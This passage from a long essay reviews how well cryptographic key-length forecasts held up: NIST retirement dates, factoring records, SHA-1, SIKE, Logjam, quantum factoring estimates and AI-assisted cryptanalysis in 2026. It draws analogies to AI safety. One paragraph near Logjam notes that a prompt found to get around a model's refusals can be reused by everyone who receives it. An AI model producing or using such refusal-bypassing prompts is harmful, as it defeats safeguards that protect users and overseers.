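The deprecated stage moves part of the decision from NIST to the user. An agency can rely on NIST's judgement until that stage, when the owner of the data has to examine the risk and decide whether to accept it. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) quotes Dustin Moody, a NIST mathematician, who describes this status as allowed "at the user's own risk".

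The first edition of *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011) had a fifth status, restricted, for algorithms that remained usable under extra conditions, and applied it to two-key Triple DES. This cipher has a strength of 120 − n bits against an attacker who has 2^n blocks of text in both plain and encrypted form. NIST's rating of 80 bits assumes 2^40 such blocks. From 2011 to 2015, agencies could still use the cipher if they encrypted no more than 2^20 blocks, about 8 megabytes, with any one key. This limit kept the strength at 100 bits, 20 more than the rating, and let NIST extend the cipher's retirement date.

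### Three more years for 1024-bit RSA

In 2005 NIST announced that agencies would move from 80 to 112 bits of strength by the end of 2010. According to Barker and Roginsky, academic research at the time suggested that attackers would have broken 1024-bit keys, or come dangerously close, by 2010. In January 2011, just after the deadline, NIST gave agencies three more years to sign with these keys, deprecating them from 2011 to 2013 and disallowing them after that.

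NIST gave two reasons: factoring had progressed more slowly than expected, and some widely used protocols still required 1024-bit keys. Researchers first reported factoring a 768-bit modulus only in December 2009, and they estimated that 1024 bits would be a thousand times harder. NIST concluded that factoring a 1024-bit modulus would probably not be realistic for another six or seven years. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so this implies that attackers' factoring capability would double roughly every eight months, close to the nine months in Lenstra's 2004 forecast.

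These two reasons support different readings of the extension. One is that NIST had room to extend the deadline, and its figures support this. In 2005 it expected 1024-bit RSA to be broken by about 2010 and set the deadline for 2010, which left almost no margin. If the six or seven years run from the 2009 record, NIST now expected the break around 2016, and it set the new deadline for 2013. The deadline had moved by three years and the expected break by about six, so the margin grew to two or three years even though agencies could use the keys for longer.

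On the other reading, NIST had to accommodate users who were not ready. If every protocol had supported longer keys by 2010, NIST would have had little reason to give up three of the six years it had gained. Barker and Roginsky write that the revised dates were meant to deal with "the realities associated with an orderly transition".

NIST's treatment of SKIPJACK, a symmetric cipher, lends some support to this second reading. NIST also rated SKIPJACK at 80 bits, but disallowed it for encryption after 2010 as planned. By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, 80 bits of symmetric strength would have lasted until 2013 and 1024-bit RSA until 2002. By Lenstra's formula, the dates were 2018 and 2006. NIST gave the extension to RSA even though both formulas had it becoming inadequate first, which is hard to explain unless users' needs counted for a good deal.

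A developer who postpones a safeguard for an AI model could offer either explanation. A claim that attackers are progressing more slowly than forecast is easier for outsiders to check, provided the developer published the forecast.

### From 2030 to 2035

For years NIST planned to require 128 bits of strength from 1 January 2031, which would have ended the use of 2048-bit RSA for new data. The 2024 draft by Barker and Roginsky keeps this plan for symmetric ciphers and for hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data. For public-key systems at 112 bits, it deprecates them instead of banning them.

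A month later, in the draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (NIST IR 8547), Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) proposed letting agencies use 2048-bit RSA until the end of 2035, five years past the previous limit. They proposed the same end date for stronger RSA and elliptic-curve keys, including 3072-bit RSA, which had previously had none.

| Algorithm | NIST rating | Earlier end date | Later end date |
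|---|---|---|---|
| SKIPJACK | 80 bits | 2010 | 2010 |
| Two-key Triple DES | 80 bits | 2010 | 2015, with a limit on data per key |
| 1024-bit RSA signatures | 80 bits | 2010 | 2013 |
| 2048-bit RSA | 112 bits | 2030 | 2035 |
| 3072-bit RSA | 128 bits | None | 2035 |

NIST set these dates because of quantum computers, which could break long RSA keys as well as short ones. Barker and Roginsky wanted to spare agencies from moving to 3072-bit RSA by 2031 and soon having to move again, to new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. They added that 112-bit security did not appear to be in "imminent danger" from ordinary computers.

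This explanation also includes both slack and unreadiness, but NIST gave less evidence for the slack than it had in 2011, when it estimated how many years away an attack was. In 2024 it offered only the judgement that there was no imminent danger, although three of the four forecasts from 2001 and 2004 would have retired 2048-bit RSA by about 2030. NIST showed some unease about this in the draft, which advises "prudent" users to consider moving to 128 bits on the original schedule and would make the move compulsory if attacks became viable. By then the move would be too late to protect messages that eavesdroppers had already stored.

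Some commenters found the dates too late, and others found them too demanding. Moody (2024) invited comments in the mailing-list thread *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, whose title misnumbers the report. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had hoped for a much faster timetable for elliptic curves. John Mattsson of Ericsson welcomed a clear date but considered 2035 very tough. He wrote that companies would have to deploy the new algorithms' first available implementations, many of which had serious bugs. An early retirement date can therefore reduce security if the replacement is immature. Mattsson expected companies to guard against this by combining old and new algorithms, and NIST's Andrew Regenscheid confirmed that agencies could continue to do so after 2035.

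Mike Ounsworth, another participant, pointed out that NIST had given itself no way to bring the dates forward if quantum computing advanced faster than expected. Mike Gardiner found it odd that a key could be fully acceptable one month and disallowed a few months later. He suggested deprecating all the old public-key algorithms in 2030 or 2033.

### New dates in 2026

IR 8547 was still a draft in mid-2026 (Encryption Consulting, 2026). NIST published the final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October. It keeps 2035 as the end date. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), it also deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, as Gardiner had suggested.

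Some agencies have less time. An executive order of June 2026 requires the most sensitive federal systems to use the new algorithms for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Coker reports that NIST wrote that these deadlines "leave little margin". "Margin" here means the time agencies have to finish the work, and giving them more of it would move the deadlines closer to a possible attack.

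There is good evidence that users are not ready. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) cites a Government Accountability Office review that found none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices. NIST estimates that replacing the algorithms in all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. If that period began in August 2024, when NIST published the first new standards, the work would finish between 2034 and 2044. Meeting the 2035 deadline would therefore require nearly the fastest pace in that range. NIST added the five years between deprecation and the ban to give older and lower-risk systems more time. Australia faces the same threat but plans to complete its transition by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*.

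On 2 December 2026, five weeks after NIST finished its timetable, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The next day Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting website certificates if an authority that vouches for them uses P-256, a common 256-bit curve. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration as Google phases out*, reported on 4 December that NIST was considering earlier dates as well. Some former government experts told him that these moves reflected future uncertainty more than a current break.

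The 2020 table put P-256 at the 128-bit level, which had no end date. Chrome will continue to accept certificate authorities that use RSA, although NIST rates RSA below P-256 when the modulus is shorter than 3072 bits. A key can therefore lose approval before one with a lower rating. NIST has begun to separate ratings from approval dates. The draft of SP 800-57 by Barker and Barker (2025) removes the periods of use and refers readers to SP 800-131A for them.

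Google could set a date about fifteen weeks away because website certificates don't last long. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that about one in four unexpired certificates depends on a P-256 authority, but that nearly all of those will expire before the deadline. Other systems would take much longer to change. American telephone companies sign caller ID to show that a number is genuine. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found that 16 of the 19 root certificates behind this system use P-256. All 16 run until 2035 or later.

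## How the recommendations compared with later record attacks

Two judgements from 1977 left far too little margin for later attacks. The US government made DES a standard with a 56-bit key, and Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, estimated that a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. By 1997 volunteers had found a DES key and factored a 129-digit number.

### Twenty million dollars for a DES key

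The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected to DES's 56-bit key from the start. In 1977 they estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in 12 hours on average. Smart and Thomé convert that price to about $86 million in recent money. The National Bureau of Standards (later NIST), which issued DES, and the NSA, which had advised on the cipher, defended the key length. The government argued that such a machine would cost far more and take many years to build.

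The critics' price was too low. Their estimate came to 10 million dollar-days, while the corrected 1980 estimate that Lenstra and Verheul cite, $50 million and two days, comes to 100 million. Wiener's 1993 design came to about 146,000 dollar-days. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, a search as efficient as Wiener's would have taken about 240 million dollar-days in 1977, 24 times the critics' estimate.

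At the same rate of doubling, however, a 24-fold difference in cost disappears in less than seven years, and people used DES for two decades. The agencies could have been right about the price in 1977 and still have chosen too short a key, because the relevant price was what an attacker would pay near the end of that period.

In 1997 volunteers found a DES key by sharing the search over the internet for about four months. Lenstra and Verheul put the expected work at four months on 3,500 PCs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's DES-cracking machine followed in 1998. Lenstra and Verheul list it at $130,000 and 112 hours, whereas Smart and Thomé list it at $200,000 and 22 hours. The lower price probably covers only the parts. The machine averaged 112 hours working alone, and it took about 22 hours in a January 1999 contest, when volunteers' PCs shared the search. At either price, a campaigning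 group could afford a machine that critics had expected only a government or a large company to pay for.

### RSA-129 and the 200-digit recommendation

Rivest's estimate appeared in August 1977 in Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, together with a message that the inventors of RSA had encrypted with a 129-digit (426-bit) modulus. In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the modulus's two prime factors and the decrypted message, "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage". More than 600 volunteers had contributed computing time on about 1,600 machines.

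The estimate of 40 quadrillion years assumed the fastest computers and the best method of 1977, and both improved. The inventors' 1978 paper was more restrained, but its estimate for smaller numbers was also too high. It gave about a century of computation for a 100-digit number, while Smart and Thomé note that numbers of this size resisted attack for barely a decade. They conclude that "estimating hardness is a tricky matter".

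The same paper also recommended a modulus of 200 digits, to leave a margin for future developments. That advice lasted much better. Researchers factored a 200-digit challenge number in May 2005, 27 years after the paper and 11 years after RSA-129. Nobody in 1978 could have foreseen the number field sieve or the internet, but the recommendation protected users against both because the inventors had chosen a number far beyond the reach of the methods they knew.

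### Factoring records since 1999

In 1991 the RSA company published a list of challenge numbers, which researchers have used to measure progress ever since. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that factoring RSA-250, the 2020 record, took roughly 2,700 core-years (years of work by one processor core) on tens of thousands of machines. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that set the record, called regular records "necessary to update cryptographic security parameters and key size recommendations", according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

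That record stood for six years, until Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. According to a summary of Lu's account by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz (*Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*), the computation took about 4,900 days of work by one graphics processor (GPU), spread over many GPUs so that it finished in about two weeks. Lu estimated the cost at $414,000. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the help of the company's model Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years. In November, Lu factored another challenge number, RSA-270, which at 895 bits is one bit short of the record.

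The table compares each of the main records with the key length that Lenstra and Verheul's 2001 formula gives for the same year, and with the minimum that was usual at the time or that NIST required. Some of the records' names contain the number of decimal digits, and others the number of bits.

| Number | Size | Date | Reported effort | 2001 formula | Usual or NIST minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
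| RSA-155 | 512 bits | August 1999 | 20 PC-years | 915 bits | 1024 bits |
| RSA-200 | 663 bits | May 2005 | 50 computer-years | 1149 bits | 1024 bits |
| RSA-768 | 768 bits | December 2009 | almost 2,000 core-years | 1323 bits | 1024 bits |
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | November 2019 | 900 core-years | 1825 bits | 2048 bits |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years | 1881 bits | 2048 bits |
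| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years | 2236 bits | 2048 bits |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years | 2236 bits | 2048 bits |

No public record has reached a recommended length. Records came closest between December 2009, when a 768-bit modulus was factored, and the end of 2013, when NIST stopped accepting 1024-bit signatures. The gap in work was then about 10 bits, compared with about 35 bits between RSA-896 and today's 2048-bit minimum. Users who ignored the advice had less protection. Smart and Thomé recall that 512-bit RSA keys were still widespread in 2000, a year after researchers had factored a 512-bit modulus.

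Nobody has publicly factored a 1024-bit RSA modulus, according to the 1 December entry on *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question. People have long expected it to happen. In 2007 a team factored a 307-digit number, which is about as long as a 1024-bit modulus but had a special form that made it easier to factor. Researchers told Campus Technology that 1024-bit RSA keys were "the next hurdle" (*Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption*, 2007).

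The obstacle to factoring a 1024-bit modulus is now mostly money. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that it would take about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or some 900 GPU-years. At the price Lu paid per GPU-day, that would cost roughly $28 million, which is more than the $10 million budget the 1996 report listed for a big company but less than a tenth of the budget it listed for an intelligence agency. The price may already be lower, because Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys and also reduced the cost of forging signatures made with them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

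### Less than half the forecast speed

Lenstra and Verheul's growth rates for computing, methods and budgets together imply that an attacker's reach in factoring grows by 1.43 bits a year. Their formula for the number field sieve converts each factoring record into an amount of work, so we can compare the records' growth with this forecast.

| Period | Forecast growth | Growth of the public record |
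|---|---|---|
| August 1999 to December 2009 | 14.8 bits | 12.6 bits |
| December 2009 to February 2020 | 14.6 bits | 2.6 bits |
| February 2020 to September 2026 | 9.4 bits | 2.7 bits |
| Whole period | 38.8 bits | 17.9 bits |

The factoring record nearly kept up with steady growth from RSA-155 for ten years and then fell far behind. RSA-896 is about as hard to factor as the number that steady growth would have reached in early 2012. The record's true growth is probably even smaller, since the formula exaggerates differences in difficulty between numbers of very different sizes.

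The forecast for 1024-bit RSA gives a similar result. It rated 1024-bit RSA in 2002 as equal in security to DES in 1982. Volunteers broke DES in 1997, and under the same assumptions attackers had gained 11.5 bits on it in those 15 years. At 1.43 bits a year, 1024-bit RSA would lose 11.5 bits in eight years, so somebody should have publicly factored a 1024-bit modulus in about 2010, but sixteen years later nobody has.

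Based on public results, Silverman's prediction of at least 20 safe years appears to have been closer. The date alone does not confirm his argument about memory, because a key also stays unbroken if nobody with enough money publicly tries to break it.

For users, errors in this direction were fairly harmless. Someone who followed the 2001 formula in 1999 would have had a key about 19 bits beyond the public record, and someone who follows it in 2026 has a margin of 39 bits. The extra margin slows computation but exposes no secrets. DES users, however, had too little margin.

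### Methods, hardware and budgets

The overall error combines several smaller ones. Progress in methods was slower than forecast, at least between 2009 and 2020. Factoring RSA-768 took almost 2,000 core-years, and factoring RSA-250, which is six times as hard by the formula, took 2,700. A core-year therefore achieved about 4.5 times as much in 2020 as in 2009, and part of this gain came from faster processors. Lenstra and Verheul had assumed that better methods alone would make factoring about 100 times easier over such a period.

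Then, after six years without a new record, three challenge numbers were factored in three months. Emmanuel Thomé, who had helped factor RSA-250, told Hall in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that he expected RSA-260 to cost about three times as much. Lu reported that sieving, the most expensive stage, cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best previously public techniques. kjfriedo stresses that this required no new mathematics. Lu adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and tuned it, with help from AI coding agents. The gain resembles an elicitation gain in an AI model, because Lu got much more out of a method that everyone already had. The sudden progress after six years also shows how little a quiet period may mean.

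Hardware also seems to have improved more slowly than forecast. Smart and Thomé report that in 2006 researchers built a $10,000 machine that took 6.4 days to find a DES key. That is 64,000 dollar-days, compared with about 607,000 for the 1998 machine. The cost fell by a factor of 9.5 in eight years, but it would have fallen by a factor of 40 if performance per dollar had doubled every 18 months. The cloud prices Smart and Thomé cite for a DES search fell by a factor of 3.3 between 2012 and 2018, compared with a factor of 16 at that rate. Neither comparison reflects the lowest cost achievable at the time. The 2006 machine used reprogrammable chips, which suit a university's budget but are slower than custom ones, and cloud prices include a profit.

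The forecast of attackers' budgets is the hardest part to check, and it may have been too low. Factoring records can't test it, because the people who set them mostly use whatever computers they can borrow. Bitcoin mining shows how much hardware people will build when computing earns money. In 2020, miners were computing about 2^66 hashes a second with chips designed for the purpose. The 2001 formula calls for 86-bit symmetric keys in that year. If each hash were a guess at a key, the miners would find an 86-bit key in six days on average, and an 80-bit key, the strength NIST accepted until 2010, in a little over two hours. Mining chips can't search for cipher keys, but an attacker who expected a comparable return could have paid for a comparable amount of hardware that can.

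The starting point of Lenstra's 2004 forecast was also uncertain. He used the $1 million design for factoring a 1024-bit modulus in a year. SHARK, a rival design from 2005, would have cost $200 million for the same job, though Smart and Thomé report that it was considered easier to build. Starting from SHARK's price, Lenstra's method would have rated 1024-bit RSA adequate until about 2012 instead of 2006.

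Errors like these can offset one another. Between 1999 and 2009 the record grew by 12.6 bits, close to the forecast 14.8, but not for the reasons forecast. Factoring RSA-768 took about 100 times as much machine time as factoring RSA-155, which accounts for 6.6 bits. Faster processors and better methods together supplied the other 6 bits, whereas Lenstra and Verheul had expected almost 7 bits from better methods alone. Researchers made up for the slower progress by using many more computers. Anyone who checked the forecast against the record alone in 2010 would have had little reason to change it, but over the next decade it was wrong by 12 bits.

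A developer who forecasts how much elicitation will improve an AI model could make the same mistake. Even if the model's score rises as fast as expected, the developer needs to know how much of the rise came from better techniques and how much from testers spending more on computation, because the two may not continue at the same pace.

### Limits of the public record

An unbroken key is weak evidence for the forecast behind it. Smart and Thomé estimated that finding a 128-bit AES key on rented computers would cost about 10^25 dollars in 2018. Such a key would have survived whether computing power doubled every 12 months or every 36, so its survival doesn't show which rate was right. Testing the forecast requires keys close to the limit of what can be broken, and people who follow good advice avoid those. The challenge numbers are useful because they protect nothing, so breaking them does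 no harm.

Factoring records also measure only one kind of attack. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, September 2026) describes an attack on "textbook" RSA, which omits the formatting that most systems apply to a message before using RSA. Ferreira judged the attack within reach of state actors, though not yet very practical. Comparing the modulus with the latest factoring record would not have warned a user about it.

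Public records also leave out secret attacks, which is a larger gap. Lenstra and Verheul considered it safe to assume that unpublished work is "many years ahead" of what the public sees. In late November 2026 a claim spread that somebody had cracked 2048-bit RSA. Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, reported that Germany's BSI was examining it and that no public evidence supported it. Publishing the two primes of a well-known 2048-bit challenge number would prove such a claim in seconds. The lack of such proof makes the claim doubtful but doesn't rule out a secret success, because an agency that wanted to keep its success secret would not publish the primes.

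Elliptic curves had the most reassuring public record. The Canadian company Certicom set a series of challenges in 1997. Researchers had solved all the 109-bit ones by 2004, but nobody had reported solving a 131-bit one when Smart and Thomé published their history in 2021. They estimated that breaking a 256-bit curve on rented computers would cost 10^26 dollars, and they considered the recommended sizes secure unless somebody built a quantum computer. If Valsorda has read the NSA's advisory of December 2026 correctly, such curves are probably much weaker than Smart and Thomé estimated, though the challenge results showed no evidence of this.

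## Breaks that longer keys did not prevent

Adding bits to a key can make up for steady progress by attackers. Occasionally, though, researchers find a method whose running time grows far more slowly as keys get longer, and then a few dozen extra bits make little difference.

The table uses an invented cipher that attackers can so far break only by trying every key. It shows how many operations an attack would take after each of three possible discoveries.

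| Key length | No discovery | Search becomes 1,024 times faster | Cost falls to its square root | Cost falls to the cube of the key length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2^128 | 2^118 | 2^64 | 2^21 |
| 256 bits | 2^256 | 2^246 | 2^128 | 2^24 |
| 512 bits | 2^512 | 2^502 | 2^256 | 2^27 |

Adding ten bits to the key makes up for the faster search, but making up for the square-root method requires doubling the key's length. In theory, a quantum computer could use the square-root method against symmetric ciphers, which is one reason to choose 256-bit AES keys. Against the cubic method, doubling the key length only multiplies the attacker's work by eight. Getting back to 2^128 operations would take a key of about seven trillion bits, or nearly a terabyte, so the user needs a different cipher.

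### SHA-1 lost 17 bits in 2005

SHA-1, a hash function from 1995, gives each file a 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures rely on nobody being able to find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Finding one by trial and error takes about 2^80 attempts, so SHA-1's expected strength was 80 bits.

In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method for finding SHA-1 collisions in about 2^69 operations, compared with 2^80 by brute force. By August, Wang and other colleagues had reduced this to 2^63. At the rate of progress Lenstra and Verheul assumed for attacks on symmetric ciphers, that 17-bit reduction would have taken 22 years.

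In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 as soon as practical and to use its successors after 2010. It later moved that deadline to the end of 2013. In February 2017 researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting website certificates signed with SHA-1 only a month earlier.

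SHA-1's length did help. It started with 80 bits of security, so the improved attack was still too expensive for almost everyone in 2005, and users had twelve years to switch. A function that started with 128 bits and lost 17 would still have had 111.

Once the new attack was known, forecasting worked again. In 2012 Bruce Schneier published an estimate by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, that falling hardware prices would cut the cost of a collision to $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. The public collision came at about the time this estimate suggested. The 2021 figure was too high. In January 2020, after further improvements to the attack, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin put the cost at about $11,000.

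### SIKE went from candidate to broken in 25 days

SIKE was a public-key system designed to resist quantum computers. It grew out of a 2011 proposal, and on 5 July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that needed only an ordinary computer.

| Version of SIKE | Intended to match | Time on one processor core | Approximate strength |
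|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 128-bit AES | 62 minutes | 43 bits |
| Largest | 256-bit AES | 20 hours 37 minutes | 47 bits |

The strengths in the last column come from counting each processor cycle as one operation. The largest version should have been about 2^128 times as hard to break as the smallest, but breaking it took only 20 times as long. Choosing the largest version as a precaution would have delayed an attacker by less than a day.

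SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure, and NIST dropped it. No standard depended on it yet, so the damage was small. Eleven years of public study had revealed no serious weakness before the break. Mathematicians had worked on factoring for much longer before anyone relied on RSA. Lenstra and Verheul had reason to restrict their forecasts to systems that experts thought unlikely to collapse.

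### Logjam and the cost of the second attack

Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key over an open line. It uses a large prime number, which doesn't have to be secret, and many servers used the same few primes. In May 2015, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues, showed that this sharing weakened security and presented an attack named Logjam.

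Most of the work in breaking such a connection depends only on the prime. After about a week of computation on one 512-bit prime, the researchers needed about a minute to break each connection that used it. For a 1024-bit prime, they estimated 45 million core-years for the computation on the prime and then 30 core-days for each connection.

The shared computation thus takes about 550 million times as much work as breaking a single connection, a difference of 29 bits. NIST had rated 1024-bit Diffie–Hellman at 80 bits. That was still reasonable for the first connection an attacker broke, but each later connection using the same prime had only about 51 bits of strength. The rating was based on an attacker with a single target, while an intelligence agency has millions. Adrian and colleagues estimated that doing the shared computation for one 1024-bit prime would let an eavesdropper read connections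 to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. Repeating it for a second prime would expose connections to 66% of the servers for one common kind of virtual private network.

Browser makers responded by refusing connections with short primes. NIST had already stopped approving 1024-bit Diffie–Hellman at the end of 2013. The researchers recommended 2048-bit primes, which made the shared computation infeasible. Longer keys therefore did solve this problem for those who used them.

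With elicitation, too, the first attacker can do most of the work. It may take months to find a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, or to fine-tune a copy of its weights, but everybody who receives the prompt or the copy can use it with almost no effort. An estimate of the effort a single attacker would need can therefore be far too high for later attackers.

### Quantum computers and 2048-bit RSA

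In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor a modulus in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the modulus's length. Lengthening an RSA modulus from 2048 to 4096 bits therefore multiplies a quantum computer's work by only about eight, while it multiplies an ordinary computer's work by hundreds of billions, according to the formula that Lenstra and Verheul used. Since no practical RSA length would stay secure for long against a large enough quantum computer, forecasters ask when somebody will have one.

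Researchers measure the size of such a machine in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Real qubits make frequent errors, so most of the qubits in these designs correct errors in the others. Researchers have reduced the number required by improving their designs, without anyone having to build the machine.

In *How to Factor 2048 Bit RSA Integers in 8 Hours Using 20 Million Noisy Qubits* (2019), Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå compared their estimate with a 2012 design that would have needed about a billion qubits. In *How to Factor 2048 Bit RSA Integers with Less than a Million Noisy Qubits* (2025), Gidney kept the 2019 hardware assumptions but let the computation run for up to a week. The number of qubits required halved roughly every 15 months from 2012 to 2025. Lenstra and Verheul had assumed that progress in ordinary factoring methods would halve the work every 18 months, so progress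 in quantum factoring also looked steady until 2025.

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without different assumptions about the hardware. Nine months later, in February 2026, researchers at the startup Iceberg Quantum published a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits. Gidney had assumed that qubits interact only with their immediate neighbours, whereas the new design assumes they can also interact over longer distances. Gidney's statement was correct, but anyone who treated 100,000 qubits as the minimum would have been wrong within a year.

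In March 2026, a group including researchers from Caltech gave a lower estimate, based on a design for computers that use individual atoms as qubits. Such a computer could run Shor's algorithm with as few as 10,000 atoms, though slowly. The group estimated that with 26,000 atoms, breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take a few days, and factoring a 2048-bit modulus would take 10 to 100 times as long. The same month, researchers at Google estimated that a faster kind of machine could break such a curve within minutes using fewer than 500,000 qubits. NIST had rated these curves as stronger than 2048-bit RSA, but a quantum computer could break them more easily.

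These estimates are for machines that nobody has built, and the lowest assume hardware that may be harder to build than a larger but simpler machine. Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030. He still supported NIST's plan to deprecate the old algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, explaining that "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

### Mosca's inequality

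Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a test for whether an organisation still has time to migrate to new algorithms. Let x be the protection period, y the time the migration needs, and z the time until somebody can break the old algorithms. If x + y > z, it is already too late to protect all its data. Barker and Barker's advice to count back from the expected break uses x and z, and Mosca's test adds y because an organisation keeps sending data under the old algorithm for years after it knows it must change.

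Suppose the clinic from the first section starts its migration at the end of 2026 and needs five years. Its records must stay secret for 30 years, and it expects a quantum computer to break its encryption at the end of 2040 (an invented date), so z = 14. Then x + y = 30 + 5 = 35, which exceeds z by 21 years. The clinic will send the last record under the old algorithm at the end of 2031. That record should stay secret until the end of 2061, but an eavesdropper who stored it can read it from the end of 2040, 21 years too early.

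To be on time, the clinic would have had to start at the end of 2005 and finish by the end of 2010. NIST published its first main post-quantum standards in 2024, so the clinic could not have met that schedule. It should still hurry, because finishing in two years instead of five would protect three more years of new records from the eavesdropper.

The clinic would be late even if the break came in 2060, so its result barely depends on the forecast. For a retailer with the same migration time whose data must stay secret for five years, x + y is 10. The retailer has four years to spare if the break comes in 2040 but none if it comes in 2036. Better forecasts of z are therefore most useful to people with short-lived secrets, since those with long-lived secrets usually already know they are late.

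### Weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

Until recently, human researchers made nearly all the discoveries that upset key-length forecasts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results from July that researchers obtained with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a design for post-quantum digital signatures, and the other improved attacks on a deliberately reduced version of AES, but neither affected any system in use.

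A more far-reaching result followed on 30 November, when Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography that it had shown to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Lattices underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for key exchange and signatures. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack requires a large quantum computer and, at the sizes people use, takes vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible.

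According to the group, the lattice attack means that if users scaled the two standards up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The attack does not weaken today's keys, but it reduces what users can expect to gain from longer ones if attacks improve, which the group thought likely. The SHA-1 attack of 2005, by contrast, took 17 bits of security from a function in daily use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

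Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they announced jointly on 5 December were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government earlier and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

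On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office had already stated that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call for a faster migration. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

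Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the clearest confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030, but Whitehouse said organisations should stop treating it as optional.

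NIST went further and announced that it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring the old algorithms, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, criticised how little NIST had explained. In its statement, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had "reported". He took this to mean the published lattice work, so NIST seemed not to have addressed the secret findings. The companies did address them in a statement two days later, but outsiders have to take their word for it.

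Anyone could compare the expected strength with the revised one for SHA-1, SIKE and Logjam, but the public has neither figure for the December weaknesses. When Google published its estimate for elliptic curves in March, its researchers withheld the details of their design but released a cryptographic proof that they had one of the stated size, so others could check the claim without seeing the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have released no such proof, and doing so might be impossible without revealing which algorithm is affected.

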